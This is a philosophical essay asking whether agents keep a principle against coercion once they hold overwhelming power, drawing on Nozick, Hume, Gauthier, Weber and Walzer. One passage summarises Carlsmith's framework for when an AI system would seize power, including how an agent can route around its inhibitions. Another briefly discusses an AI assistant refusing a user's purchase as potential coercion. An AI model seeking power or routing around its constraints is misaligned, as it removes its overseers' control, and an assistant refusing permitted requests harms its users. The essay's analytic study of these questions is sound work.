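# Does a Principle of Refusing Coercion Survive Overwhelming Power?

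## What the question asks and how an answer could be tested

A non-coercion principle is a commitment not to use force or threats to make other people act or to stop them from acting. Individuals, religious and political movements and some states have held versions of it. They have usually adopted it when they could not have forced anyone, which makes it hard to know how strong the commitment is. A movement without weapons gives up little by renouncing them, because force would probably have failed or brought punishment from its opponents that outweighed any likely gain.

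When an agent refrains from coercion that would have failed or drawn punishment, its restraint is untested and reveals little about its principles. A real test needs a situation in which force would work. Gandhi drew this distinction when he contrasted the non-violence of the strong with that of the weak. The extreme case is overwhelming power, which is the ability to impose an outcome on others who cannot resist, retaliate or leave. Given such power, some agents who profess the principle may behave exactly as they did before, while others may begin to coerce, showing that their earlier restraint was only caution.

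### Threats, offers and force

The modern debate about coercion starts from a 1969 article by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. As summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another when he wants to keep her from doing something, credibly tells her that he will impose a bad consequence if she does it, and she holds back partly to avoid that consequence. These conditions cover only threats, and only those that succeed. Both limits fit badly with overwhelming power. A ruler who can simply lock people up has no need to influence their choices, so under the 1969 conditions he coerces nobody.

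Other writers have therefore restored force to the definition. In *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maximilian Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which leaves the person to choose but arranges things so that only compliance avoids harm. The definition has to include both here, because the question is about the very powerful. In this report, coercion means getting someone to act, or stopping them from acting, by force or by a threat to make them worse off.

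Whether a proposal makes someone worse off depends on a baseline, meaning how things would have gone without the proposal. We need a baseline to tell threats from offers because both have the same grammar ("I will do this if and only if you do that"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company. Nozick showed how much the choice of baseline matters with the case of an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick let the victim's preference decide which baseline applies, and a slave would naturally pick the moral one.

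Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the standard later treatment, made morality part of the test from the start. On his account, a proposal coerces if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which usually means violating his rights, and leaves him no reasonable choice but to give in. The second condition excludes wrongful but trivial threats.

The choice of baseline matters more as power grows. A ruler who has been in charge long enough decides what usually happens, so against the statistical baseline every small mercy looks like an offer rather than a threat. The moral baseline avoids this problem, but a ruler who sincerely believes that his subjects have no right to what he withholds will still not see himself as threatening them.

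Coercion also needs to be distinguished from persuasion, looser kinds of influence and domination. John Stuart Mill allowed people to reason with a man, persuade him or entreat him for his own good, but not to compel him or harm him if he refused. Persuasion in this sense leaves the person's options unchanged. Looser kinds of influence, such as disapproval, manipulation or deception, act on what someone feels or believes. They can be wrong without being coercive, though the boundary is unclear, since Mill himself wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion". Domination means being subject to someone's unchecked ability to interfere, whether or not they use it.

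### A supplier who will not sell

One example shows how a powerful agent might get its way without coercing anyone, at least on some definitions. The economist Friedrich Hayek imagined settlers at an oasis who had expected to buy water at a reasonable price, but find that one owner controls the only spring. If they must do whatever he demands in order to live, Hayek said, he coerces them. In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom* (1981), the libertarian critic Ronald Hamowy asked at what price the sale becomes coercive, since without competitors there is no competitive price to compare it with. He also imagined an owner who believes the spring is sacred and refuses to sell at any price. This owner forces no action on the settlers, so Hayek's definition does not cover him, yet they are worse off than in Hayek's example because they will die of thirst.

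Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, gave the opposite answer in a chapter that Mises Daily published as *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*. For him, refusing to trade is never coercion. The spring's owner did not make the desert or poison the other springs. Rothbard's best argument concerns the only doctor in a town struck by an epidemic. If the doctor coerces people by refusing to treat them, they may use force to stop him, and forcing a man to work is slavery.

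The argument counts against calling every refusal coercive, but it is weaker where the supplier has arranged the dependence. The philosopher David Zimmerman described an employer who offers starvation wages on an island while preventing anyone from building a boat. He judged the offer coercive because the employer keeps people from reaching something better. Rothbard's remark about poisoned springs suggests that he would have objected to some cases of this kind too. Joan McGregor went further and argued that it doesn't matter who caused the dependence. In her view, it is enough that the weaker party has nowhere else to go, and that the stronger party controls whether they suffer some serious evil and takes advantage of this.

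In newer examples, too, whether something counts as coercion depends heavily on whether the person can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat for its user. They see no coercion as long as the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the same refusal could be coercive, and whoever set its rules would be the coercer. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe firms that control the online gateways to job openings and could extract private information by threatening to lock people out.

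On the definition above, the owner who flatly refuses to sell threatens nobody, because he demands nothing, though he may still be doing something terrible. The owner who says "work for me or go without" makes a threat if the settlers have some claim to the water, and an offer if they have none. If his guards push the settlers back from the spring, he is using force, which Rothbard would call defence of property. So an agent that owned every necessity could get almost anything it wanted while keeping a non-coercion principle as Rothbard understood it, an opportunity a weak agent never has.

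### Two distinctions inside the principle

The absolute form of the principle allows no exception, while the defensive form allows force against those who coerce first. Rothbard holds the defensive form, treating aggressive violence as criminal and defensive violence as entirely just. Immanuel Kant argued similarly that the state's coercion can be legitimate when it prevents a hindrance to freedom.

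Applying the defensive form requires knowing who started the conflict, which requires a theory of what belongs to whom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* remarks that the notion of aggression seems to require a prior account of people's rights. The guards at the spring are defenders or aggressors depending on who has a right to the water. Someone who holds the absolute form can call off the guards without settling who has that right, but will have to stand by when others use force.

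The other distinction is between refusing coercion as a side constraint and minimising it as a goal. A side constraint forbids the agent to coerce anyone, even when doing so would lead to less coercion overall, whereas the goal of minimising coercion can require the agent to coerce people. Nozick drew this contrast in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man can stop a killer from murdering three people only by killing a fourth, innocent person. A side constraint against killing forbids this, but a goal of minimising killings supports it. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a textbook summary, gives a more political example, in which officials punish a person they know to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights.

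The two kinds of believer look alike while they are weak, because neither can stop the killer or the mob. Both refrain from violence themselves and perhaps say the same things about it. Their disagreement shows only when one of them could intervene. Even Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when breaking one would avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror", and a very powerful agent will more often be able to avert a catastrophe.

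### A model with two agents

A small calculation makes the problem of untested restraint more exact. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose an agent coerces when

gain > (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty) + aversion to coercing.

Suppose the gain from coercion is 10, and retaliation is a 50% chance of a penalty of 40, for an expected penalty of 20. A reluctant agent has an aversion of 3 to using coercion, and a committed agent has an aversion of 30.

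| Situation | Gain | Expected penalty | Reluctant agent's total cost | Committed agent's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation possible | 10 | 20 | 23: refrains | 50: refrains |
| Retaliation impossible | 10 | 0 | 3: coerces | 30: refrains |

In the top row, even an agent with no aversion to coercion would refrain, because the expected penalty of 20 exceeds the gain of 10. We therefore can't learn anything about an agent's principles from its restraint there, however long we watch. Restraint becomes informative once the expected penalty drops below the gain, which happens here when the chance of the penalty falls below 25%. At a 10% chance the expected penalty is 4, so an agent that still refrains must have an aversion of at least 6. The reluctant agent would already have started coercing when the chance fell below 17.5%. An observer can therefore learn something before the agent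 has overwhelming power. But even if the agent refrains when it is completely safe from retaliation, we learn only that its aversion is at least 10, not whether it would refrain for a prize of 50.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed a richer framework of the same general kind to analyse when an AI system would have reason to seize power. It includes the chance of success, how much the agent minds failing, how much it minds the steps along the way (which he calls inhibition), how much it wants what success would bring, and how good its best alternative is. He argues that when an agent can win easily and by many routes, failure stops mattering much, and its inhibitions matter less because it can look for a route they do not cover.

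That is a serious problem for the simple model, which gives each agent a single aversion to coercing. Suppose the committed agent has an aversion of 30 to open force but only 4 to buying up every spring and refusing to sell. It could not afford the springs while it was weak. Now it can, and the 10 it gains from getting its way outweighs the aversion of 4. It buys the springs and may honestly believe it has kept its word. The model also allows a large enough gain to outweigh any finite aversion, whereas a strict side constraint rules out coercion regardless of the gain. The closest the model can come to such a constraint is an infinite aversion.

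### Four ways power can undo the principle

In the bottom row of the table, the only change to the reluctant agent is that nobody can hurt it any more, so it has lost its fear.

Power can also increase the gain from coercion. A weak faction might win a street or a concession by force, while a government with no rivals might settle a country's laws for generations. If the gain rises from 10 to 35 while the committed agent's aversion stays at 30, that agent coerces too.

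The agent may also change. Years of deference might reduce its aversion to coercion from 30 to 8, so that a gain of 10 is enough to outweigh it. A movement or a state can change in this way without anyone changing their mind, because the people who eventually hold power may not be the ones who made the promise.

The remaining reason an agent might coerce is to protect other people, and a stronger principle against coercion can strengthen that reason. An agent might be able to stop someone from coercing three people only by coercing one bystander, with nothing to gain and no penalty to fear. If the agent wants to minimise coercion and counts each victim equally, a reluctant agent that gives each act of coercion a weight of 3 compares 9 with 3. A committed agent that gives each act a weight of 30 compares 90 with 30, so it has a stronger reason to coerce the bystander. A side constraint blocks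 this reasoning because it forbids coercion even to prevent more coercion. A defensive principle also protects the innocent bystander, but it permits force against the aggressor, and a strong agent can reach many more aggressors than a weak one.

Evidence on one of these routes may be of little use in understanding another. An experiment that gives people power for an afternoon can show how they act when they don't have to fear punishment, but it is hardly a test of what twenty years in office would do to them.

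### Five outcomes

When the holder of a non-coercion principle gains the power to impose outcomes, or comes within reach of it, five things can happen.

- The holder keeps the principle while holding the power.
- The holder keeps the principle by giving up the power, or by declining to take it.
- The holder reinterprets the principle, for instance by narrowing what counts as coercion or widening what counts as defence.
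- The holder passes the coercing to others, such as police, allies or subordinates, and refrains in person.
- The holder abandons the principle.

The answer is a plain yes only if the holder keeps both the principle and the power. Showing this requires evidence that force was available and would have worked, that the holder knew this, and that there was something worth taking. A ruler who leaves alone a province he never wanted, for example, has not been tempted to take it. Giving up power is good evidence of sincerity, but it ends the test, and whoever takes the power next may not hold the same principle.

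Reinterpretation is the outcome easiest to mistake for the principle surviving, because the holder keeps using the same words. A test should therefore define coercion by what the holder said while weak. If a movement once denounced a landlord's control of the wells as coercion, but now owns the wells and calls that control ordinary property, its principle has changed. The test for delegation is whether the people doing the coercing would or could have acted without the holder's orders, money or consent.

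## The argument that restraint depends on rough equality of power

According to the oldest arguments on the question, the strong will coerce the weak, and according to some, they would have no reason not to. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent 38 ships against Melos, a Spartan colony that had refused to join the Athenian empire. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to offer terms. In the *Melian Dialogue*, Thucydides has the envoys refuse to discuss whether Athens had any right to the island. They say that among practical people the standard of justice "depends on the equality of power to compel".

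The Melians therefore argued from Athenian interests. Fairness protects everyone, they said, and Athens would want that protection if it ever fell. Neutral states would also see what happened to Melos, expect to be next and become enemies. The Athenian envoys replied that Athens would take the risk. Sparing Melos seemed more dangerous to them, because their subjects believed that Athens left states alone only out of fear. Melos refused to submit and surrendered after a siege. The Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and sent 500 colonists to the island.

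The envoys also claimed that men, by a law of their nature, rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same if they had the same power. This prediction about behaviour leaves open whether the strong have any reason to behave differently.

### The ring and the weaker creatures

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates with a view he says he doesn't hold. On this view, people would like to wrong others and go unpunished, but they fear being wronged even more. Most of them can't do wrong without also suffering it, so they agree not to wrong each other. Justice is this compromise, and a man strong enough to do without it would be mad to accept it. Glaucon adds that people keep to the agreement unwillingly, and rightly so, because the unjust life is better.

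In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges to show that people act justly only unwillingly. Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, finds a ring that makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon says that if a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, they would act alike. His brother Adeimantus says that people who condemn injustice are usually too weak to commit it, and that they do commit it as soon as they get the power. He allows two exceptions, for people with a divinely inspired hatred of injustice and people who have attained knowledge.

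The ring gives Gyges secrecy rather than strength, so he is safe only while nobody finds him out. The Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined an imbalance that needs no secrecy. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he describes a rational species that lives among humans but is too weak to resist us or ever make us feel its resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would not restrain us at all, and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves.

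Hume reached this conclusion because he thought the rules of justice, by which he mainly meant rules about property and promises, bind us only because they are useful. He tested the idea by imagining situations where they would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would bother with property. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will save them. With the weak creatures, the rules are useless to the stronger side because it can take what it wants without suffering for it.

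The American philosopher John Rawls later used the term "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which such rules have a point. Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, include rough equality of powers and vulnerability to attack among these conditions. They also connect the two stories by arguing that Gyges, with the ring on, is to other people what Hume's humans are to the creatures.

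### Gauthier's bargain

The most developed modern version of this argument comes from the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, who wanted to show that even an egoist has reason to be moral. He sets out the full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983), a lecture he gave while finishing the book, illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each show one side of a coin.

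| A shows | B shows | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | $2 | $2 |
| Heads | Tails | –$3 | $3 |
| Tails | Heads | $3 | –$3 |
| Tails | Tails | $1 | $1 |

Each player does better by showing tails, whatever the other does, so two egoists get $1 each when they could have had $2 each. Gauthier's solution is to become a conditional cooperator, someone who shows heads when she expects heads and tails when she expects tails. In the book he calls this constrained maximisation. If other people can tell what sort of player she is, other conditional cooperators will show her heads and she will get $2. They will show tails to an egoist, who will get $1. This holds even for someone who plays only once, because it depends on others reading her intentions, not on her reputation.

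Suppose every partner is a conditional cooperator, and that conditional cooperators always recognise each other and spot an egoist with probability *d*. Using the payoffs in the table, the egoist expects *d* × $1 + (1 – *d*) × $3, or 3 – 2*d* dollars. The cooperator gets $2, so egoism is the worse policy whenever partners spot more than half of the egoists. Gauthier accepts that how well people can actually do this is an empirical question.

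Now suppose that A is strong enough to turn B's coin over. A shows tails, turns B's coin to heads and collects $3. This works even if B knows what A is going to do. Koons (1994) identifies two conditions that Gauthier's argument needs: everyone must be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice, and people must have a reasonable chance of recognising each other's dispositions. Overwhelming power can defeat the argument even when the second condition holds, because the strong player is no longer worse off under injustice.

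### The premises

The reasoning that these texts share can be set out in three steps.

1. The reason to refrain from coercing others is mutual advantage. Each side gains from the other's restraint and cooperation, and has to offer its own in return.
2. Overwhelming power lets its holder have those gains without offering anything.
3. So the holder of overwhelming power has no reason to refrain.

Only Glaucon comes close to stating the whole argument, and he presents it as other people's view. Hume accepts it for justice but not for the duty to treat others humanely. Gauthier accepts something like the first step but denies that the second is true of human beings.

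### Does power remove the advantage?

The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, thought we accept morality because we are vulnerable to other people and can all benefit from cooperating with them. Overwhelming power removes the vulnerability by definition, but it removes the need for cooperation only where force can obtain the same benefits. Force can get a field dug, but it is much worse at getting honest advice or friendship. Using force also costs money. If A has to spend more than $1 to turn B's coin over, A does better by agreeing to show heads. Formal models of rulers who gain by restraint build on the same idea.

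Gauthier answers Glaucon that humans are "neither all-powerful nor all-sufficient", so even Gyges would need other people. Morris and Singpurwalla reply that this may show only that Gyges needs to be just to some of them. He could deal fairly with his queen and his courtiers and rob everyone else. I think this reply succeeds against Gauthier, and rulers who look after a small circle of supporters are fairly common.

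Gauthier adopts a rule from John Locke that nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by worsening other people's position. But he needs the rule because people won't reliably keep an agreement they were forced into, so someone who doesn't need their agreement can ignore the rule. In 2013 he revised the theory so that rational people consider the outcomes in which nobody can gain except at another's expense, and choose the one that gives the worst-placed party the largest possible share of its potential gain. A player who reasoned like this would leave B's coin alone, but he would have to care about B's share from the start, and the egoist needed to be persuaded to do that.

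The encyclopedia describes another way the powerless might get protection. Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she recognises duties to his dog. The dog has nothing to offer Jane, but Bob does. This arrangement could protect many weak people who have strong friends. It fails if Jane also has overwhelming power over Bob.

The Melians' point about the future is harder for the strong to dismiss. Athens was far stronger than Melos but had no such lead over Sparta. About a decade later it lost its fleet and then the war, and the historian Xenophon reports that the Athenians feared they would suffer what they had done to Melos. A state can easily mistake a local or temporary advantage for overwhelming power. That risk gives it a prudential reason for restraint, which weakens as its position becomes more secure.

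### Reasons that do not depend on strength

The argument's first step treats mutual advantage as the only reason to refrain from coercion. If there are other reasons, many may remain after the advantage is gone.

Hume himself gives a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on equality of power. He says the laws of humanity would leave us "bound" to treat weak creatures gently, even if they couldn't hurt us. This rules out cruelty but not coercion. In Hume's description, the creatures must hand over whatever we want as soon as we want it, and our compassion is their only protection. A master could treat them kindly and still force them to obey. So humanity might limit what the strong do to the weak without preserving a non-coercion principle.

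Hume also knew that humane feeling could fail to restrain people. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood to those peoples as humans stand to animals, and that it led Europeans to throw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Plato replies that injustice harms the unjust person. Socrates argues in Book IV that reason governs the competitive desires and the appetites in a just soul, much as a healthy body has its parts in order. Nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, whatever money and power come with it, and a ruined soul is worse. If Socrates is right, the ring cannot protect Gyges from this harm, because his own injustice causes it.

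The weak point is the link between an orderly soul and decent treatment of other people. It is easy to imagine a conqueror who is calm and controls his appetites. Morris and Singpurwalla present the problem as a dilemma. If reason is only a means of working out how to satisfy our desires, following it may sometimes lead to injustice. If following reason means being just at any cost, it is unclear why doing so should make us happy.

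Socrates returns to the subject in Book IX, where McAleer, in *The Republic's Second Question Answered*, counts three and a half arguments that the just life is happier. In one passage, Socrates imagines a god carrying off a man with his household and fifty slaves to a place where no free person can help him. The man would be terrified and would have to flatter his slaves, and Socrates thinks tyrants live like this. The description fits an insecure tyrant well, but a ruler whom nobody could resist would not need to flatter anyone.

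Followers of Immanuel Kant reject the first step. They hold that we owe other rational beings just treatment because they are rational, regardless of their strength. Hume describes his creatures as rational, so a Kantian would give them the same standing as anyone else. Nozick rested his side constraints on a similar idea. Of the three replies, this one fits a non-coercion principle best, since it concerns what the strong may do to people and not just how gently they do it. It need not support the absolute form of the principle, which Kant himself did not hold.

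The Kantian reply has difficulty explaining why a reason should bind someone whose aims it does not serve. Gauthier thought his own approach was better because it doesn't need that claim and starts from premises the egoist already accepts. Morris and Singpurwalla judge that the Kantian reply may be the most promising answer to Glaucon and also the hardest to work out, which seems fair to me. But Gauthier's approach offers nothing to the people at issue here, who have nothing to bargain with.

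### Reasons and motives

The strong may still have a reason to refrain from coercion even if they no longer want to. If the Kantians are right, the Athenians had a conclusive reason to spare Melos, but they didn't act on it. So even if the replies above are sound, they are little help in predicting what a powerful agent will do.

A motive can also outlast the reason for acquiring it. Gauthier called the choice to become a cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". Someone who has made this change no longer checks whether each act of cooperation benefits her. An agent that became a cooperator while it was weak might keep its word even after it could safely break it.

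Relying on this has two problems. Critics of Gauthier have often questioned whether people who learn to cooperate lose the disposition to cheat. The disposition he recommends is also narrow, because it covers only people whose cooperation she expects and needs. It doesn't require her to spare someone who has nothing to offer and no way to refuse. To refrain from coercing such a person, she would need a broader disposition, such as a habit of keeping promises or a dislike of hurting people. Many people probably do develop one, but Gauthier's argument gives them no reason to.

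The encyclopedia also mentions the philosopher Anita Superson's "motive skeptic", who thinks acting morally is enough and the motive doesn't matter. This view is tolerable among equals but a poor guide to choosing whom to trust with overwhelming power.

### What imagined cases can settle

Thought experiments are useful for separating things that usually occur together. The ring removes the fear of punishment. Glaucon also proposes the opposite test, in which a just man has a reputation for injustice and suffers terribly for it, because otherwise we couldn't tell whether he loved justice or its rewards. Hume's creatures show that a justification based on mutual advantage does not cover the powerless. This follows from the justification itself, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

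The two stories don't show how many people would use the ring. Glaucon says that nobody would resist, but this is a guess supported by a story about a shepherd, and readers who find it convincing are relying on what they already believed. Adeimantus allows for exceptions, which makes the guess more modest, but he doesn't say how rare such people are. In both stories, the powerful are also perfectly safe from the start. Real agents usually gain power gradually, which gives them time to form habits and find excuses, and they are seldom sure how safe they are.

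Athens did conquer Melos, although Thucydides composed the speeches. But the conquest does not show power leading a state to abandon a principle against coercion, because Athens already ruled an empire by force and its envoys did not claim to oppose coercion.

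## The argument that power creates a duty to use force

The Athenians at Melos wanted an empire, but a powerful agent that wants nothing for itself may still conclude that it has to coerce people. Suppose a hermit who has renounced force sees soldiers preparing to massacre a village. He has no weapon and no way to warn anyone, so nobody blames him for the deaths. Now suppose a ruler has also renounced force, but could order a nearby garrison to stop the soldiers at no risk. If he doesn't give the order, most people will think he shares the blame, even though he has kept the same principle as the hermit.

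The reasoning against the ruler goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who can prevent a grave harm at little cost has some responsibility to prevent it.
2. Only force can prevent some grave harms.
3. Someone who could use force to prevent such a harm, and refuses, chooses to let it happen.
4. So anyone with enough power will sometimes have a duty to use force.

A kind person will find this argument more persuasive than a selfish person will, and it does not depend on fear or greed. If the hermit became king, he would acquire many duties to use force without changing his mind about anything.

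### What the premises leave out

The ability to save people does seem to bring responsibility in ordinary rescues, such as pulling a child out of a pond, but it doesn't settle what one may do to save them. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs, but hardly anyone thinks she has a duty to do it. The argument therefore also needs the premise that force is an acceptable means in the case at hand. People who hold the defensive form of the principle already accept this premise about force against the soldiers, so for them the argument turns a permission into a duty. But it gives people who hold the absolute form, and therefore reject the premise, no reason to accept it.

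Responsibility also depends on what people have taken on. In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) thinks private citizens probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He compares this to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. A politician gives up some of this protection by seeking office and claiming to act for others. An agent that becomes powerful by inventing a weapon has made no such claim, and the villagers have not asked it to govern them. It may still owe them a rescue, but the rescue would not entitle it to run the village afterwards.

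Some pacifists have denied that any harm can be prevented only by force. The Satyagraha Foundation's *Introduction to Non-violence*, a text from the 1940s, describes advocates of non-violent direct action who believed that their method could resolve any conflict. That is hard to accept for a massacre in progress, because non-violent resistance works largely by withdrawing cooperation, and killers who want only their victims' deaths need little cooperation from them. But the premise is only that some harms can be prevented only by force, so whoever holds the power still has to judge whether a particular harm is one of them.

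The ruler knows what will happen and could stop it, so his refusal is a choice. But it doesn't follow that letting the soldiers kill is as bad as killing. The ruler may deserve blame for his silence and still be much less guilty than the soldiers.

### Weber's two ethics

In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture to students in Munich in 1919, the German sociologist Max Weber made the classic case that people are responsible for what they allow. He distinguished an ethic of conviction, whose followers do what is right and leave the results to God, from an ethic of responsibility, whose followers answer for the foreseeable results of their conduct, including those that come about through other people's ordinary failings. Weber said that the Gospel forbids resisting evil by force, but that a politician must resist it by force because otherwise he is responsible for the evil winning.

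Weber respected the Gospel's rule but thought people had to follow all of it or none of it. A person who follows it should not even go on strike, because strikes compel others. He thought this way of life had dignity for a saint who stays out of politics.

Weber did not think that the ethic of responsibility let rulers do whatever they liked, and he thought no ethical theory could establish when a good end justifies a dangerous means. He also warned that a leader who uses violence needs followers and has to reward them with loot, power or revenge, so what the leader achieves depends more on their motives than on his own. This is a problem for the claim that the ruler can stop the massacre at no risk. The garrison will do the fighting, and the ruler will have to live with whatever it does next, which he may not be able to control even if he has overwhelming power over his enemies.

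By the end of the lecture, Weber had softened the contrast. He said that the two ethics complete each other, and that even a responsible politician may reach a point where he can go no further against his conscience. Walzer complains that Weber never says where that point is.

### Niebuhr and the boycott

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr was national chairman of the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, before he broke with pacifism in the early 1930s. In *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932) he argued that non-violent pressure also coerces. The conservative journal Modern Age quotes his conclusion that once we accept that society needs coercion to hold together, "we can make no absolute distinctions" between violent and non-violent coercion. One of his examples was Gandhi's boycott of British cotton, which he said left children in Manchester underfed.

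If Niebuhr is right, someone who organised boycotts while he was weak never held the absolute form of the principle. He was already coercing people by the only means he had, and an army would just give him a stronger means. But a boycott counts as coercion, in the sense used here, only if its targets have some claim to the customers they lose. Indian buyers owed Manchester nothing, so the example shows that non-violence can hurt people, but not that it coerces them. Niebuhr's argument works better for protesters who physically block a road.

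A boycott also differs from an army in practice. Atack (2012), in *Civil Resistance, Transformative Nonviolence and the State*, explains that campaigns of this kind rely on the idea that rulers need the cooperation of the people they rule. A boycott therefore needs thousands of willing participants and collapses when they stop believing in it, whereas someone with overwhelming power can act without them. If he thinks of his army as a larger boycott, he will overlook the loss of this check on what he can do to others.

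Niebuhr later added that relying on non-violence was irresponsible when there was no reason to expect it to stop a totalitarian regime. He thought Gandhi had the advantage of an opponent with some conscience. This is a better argument for force than the one about boycotts because it doesn't require treating all pressure as the same.

### Dirty hands

Walzer tries to show that a politician can be right to break a moral rule and still be guilty of breaking it. He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When the politician arrives in the colony's capital, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings and that the bombs will go off within 24 hours. His officials ask him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician has often denounced torture and still believes it is always wrong, but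 he gives the order.

In Walzer's view, the politician who ordered the torture made the right choice in terms of its results but also committed a moral crime. This is what Walzer means by dirty hands. If the politician is a good man, he will believe himself guilty, because the rule against torture still applies when someone has strong reasons to break it.

The prisoner suffers as much as he would under a politician without scruples, so the principle has not protected him. It may protect other people later, if guilt makes the politician reluctant to give such an order again. Some utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, explain guilt this way, as a useful feeling that keeps people from breaking good rules too quickly. Walzer replies that anyone who came to see his guilt as merely useful would probably stop feeling it.

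Walzer does not think private guilt is enough either. He admires Weber's tragic hero, who does wrong for his cause and suffers for it, but notes that such a man "himself fixes the price he pays". Walzer would prefer a definite penalty for a definite crime. Such a penalty is hard to impose on someone with overwhelming power, because nobody can punish him without his consent. If he volunteered for punishment, he would still be choosing his own penalty.

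### One forcible act against five

The politician with the bombs faces a single emergency. An agent strong enough to stop everyone else from coercing others could treat every act of coercion in the world as such an emergency, and it would have to coerce people to stop those acts. Some people make a similar case for letting one actor police dangerous AI.

Nozick called the goal of minimising rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but replaces happiness with a weighted total of violations.

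Suppose a raider intends to force five villagers to work for him, and a powerful neighbour who gains nothing either way can prevent this by locking up one person. Suppose also that each coerced person counts equally, no matter who coerces them. Verdicts on whether the neighbour should act depend on who would be locked up.

| Person locked up | Absolute side constraint | Defensive principle | Minimising coercion |
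|---|---|---|---|
| The raider, as he sets out | Forbids | Permits | Requires: 1 against 5 |
| The raider's innocent sister, to make him turn back | Forbids | Forbids | Requires: 1 against 5 |
| A man with a 25% chance of becoming such a raider | Forbids | Forbids | Requires: 1 against an expected 1.25 |

The goal of minimising coercion supports locking up a possible raider whenever the chance that he will take five people exceeds 20%. Under this goal, if the neighbour finds 100 men who each have a 25% chance, it should lock up all of them. It will coerce 100 people and can expect to save 125, but about 75 of its prisoners would never have hurt anyone. While the neighbour was weak, it did not face this choice because it could not have held 100 men.

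Nozick discusses the possible raider's case at the level of countries. A country may strike first if another is about to attack it, but not merely because the other is growing stronger and might attack one day. He argues that the difference is whether the harm still depends on a further decision to do wrong, not how probable it is. If a country were about to set off a device with a 20% chance of conquering its neighbour, the neighbour could attack to stop it. It could not attack over a 20% chance of war some years away, because that war would still depend on such a decision. The possible raider has not yet decided to do wrong either.

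One objection is that the defender may be too weak to stop him by the time he makes it. Nozick accepts this risk and still thinks it reasonable to forbid interference. The risk is small for an agent that can be sure of remaining overwhelmingly powerful, so such an agent has one less excuse for striking first. But it may have to keep others weak to stay that powerful. Nozick asks whether the strongest protection agency in a territory may forbid people to join or strengthen a rival, and his principle implies that it may not. An agent that accepts this and wants to enforce non-coercion must be willing to lose the power it needs to do so.

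Nozick also uses a simple game to show why agents would be tempted to strike first anyway. Each of two people can try to join a protection agency while stopping the other from joining one. If only one of them tries, he gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both try, they get 5 each, and if neither does, they get *x* each. As long as *x* is less than 10, trying is better for each of them, whatever the other does. If *x* is 7, they end up with 5 each when they could have had 7. Good intentions may not help, because each person trusts himself not to abuse a dominant position more than he trusts the other. Nozick alludes to the historian Lord Acton's warning that power corrupts, and wonders whether anyone can be reasonably confident even about himself.

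The defensive principle looks like a sensible compromise in the table, which assumes that everyone knows who the raider is. But when one agency dominates a territory, Nozick writes, "Its power makes it the arbiter of correctness." He means that the agency can enforce its mistakes as easily as its sound judgments. He also requires it to compensate people whom it disadvantages by stopping them from enforcing their own rights, but admits that it might not. His account assumes that people generally do what morality requires, which is in doubt when nobody can make them.

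### Whether the constraint makes sense

Many philosophers find it odd that a side constraint forbids the neighbour to lock up the sister. If coercion is so bad, it seems we should want less of it. Nozick raised this problem himself, and the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler developed it into a charge of inconsistency against deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Hogan explains the charge using a rule against killing the innocent. The rule forbids killing one person to prevent five such killings, yet its supporters should apparently prefer an outcome in which more people obey it. Common intuition supports the rule. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes the intuition that people aren't released from their own obligations when others are about to break theirs.

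Nozick's defence is that people are separate, and each of them has only one life. No larger social being benefits when someone sacrifices one person for the rest. Using the sister benefits the five villagers but does not compensate her for her loss. The obvious reply is that the villagers are separate people too. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Separateness might give people strong but not unlimited protection against being used.

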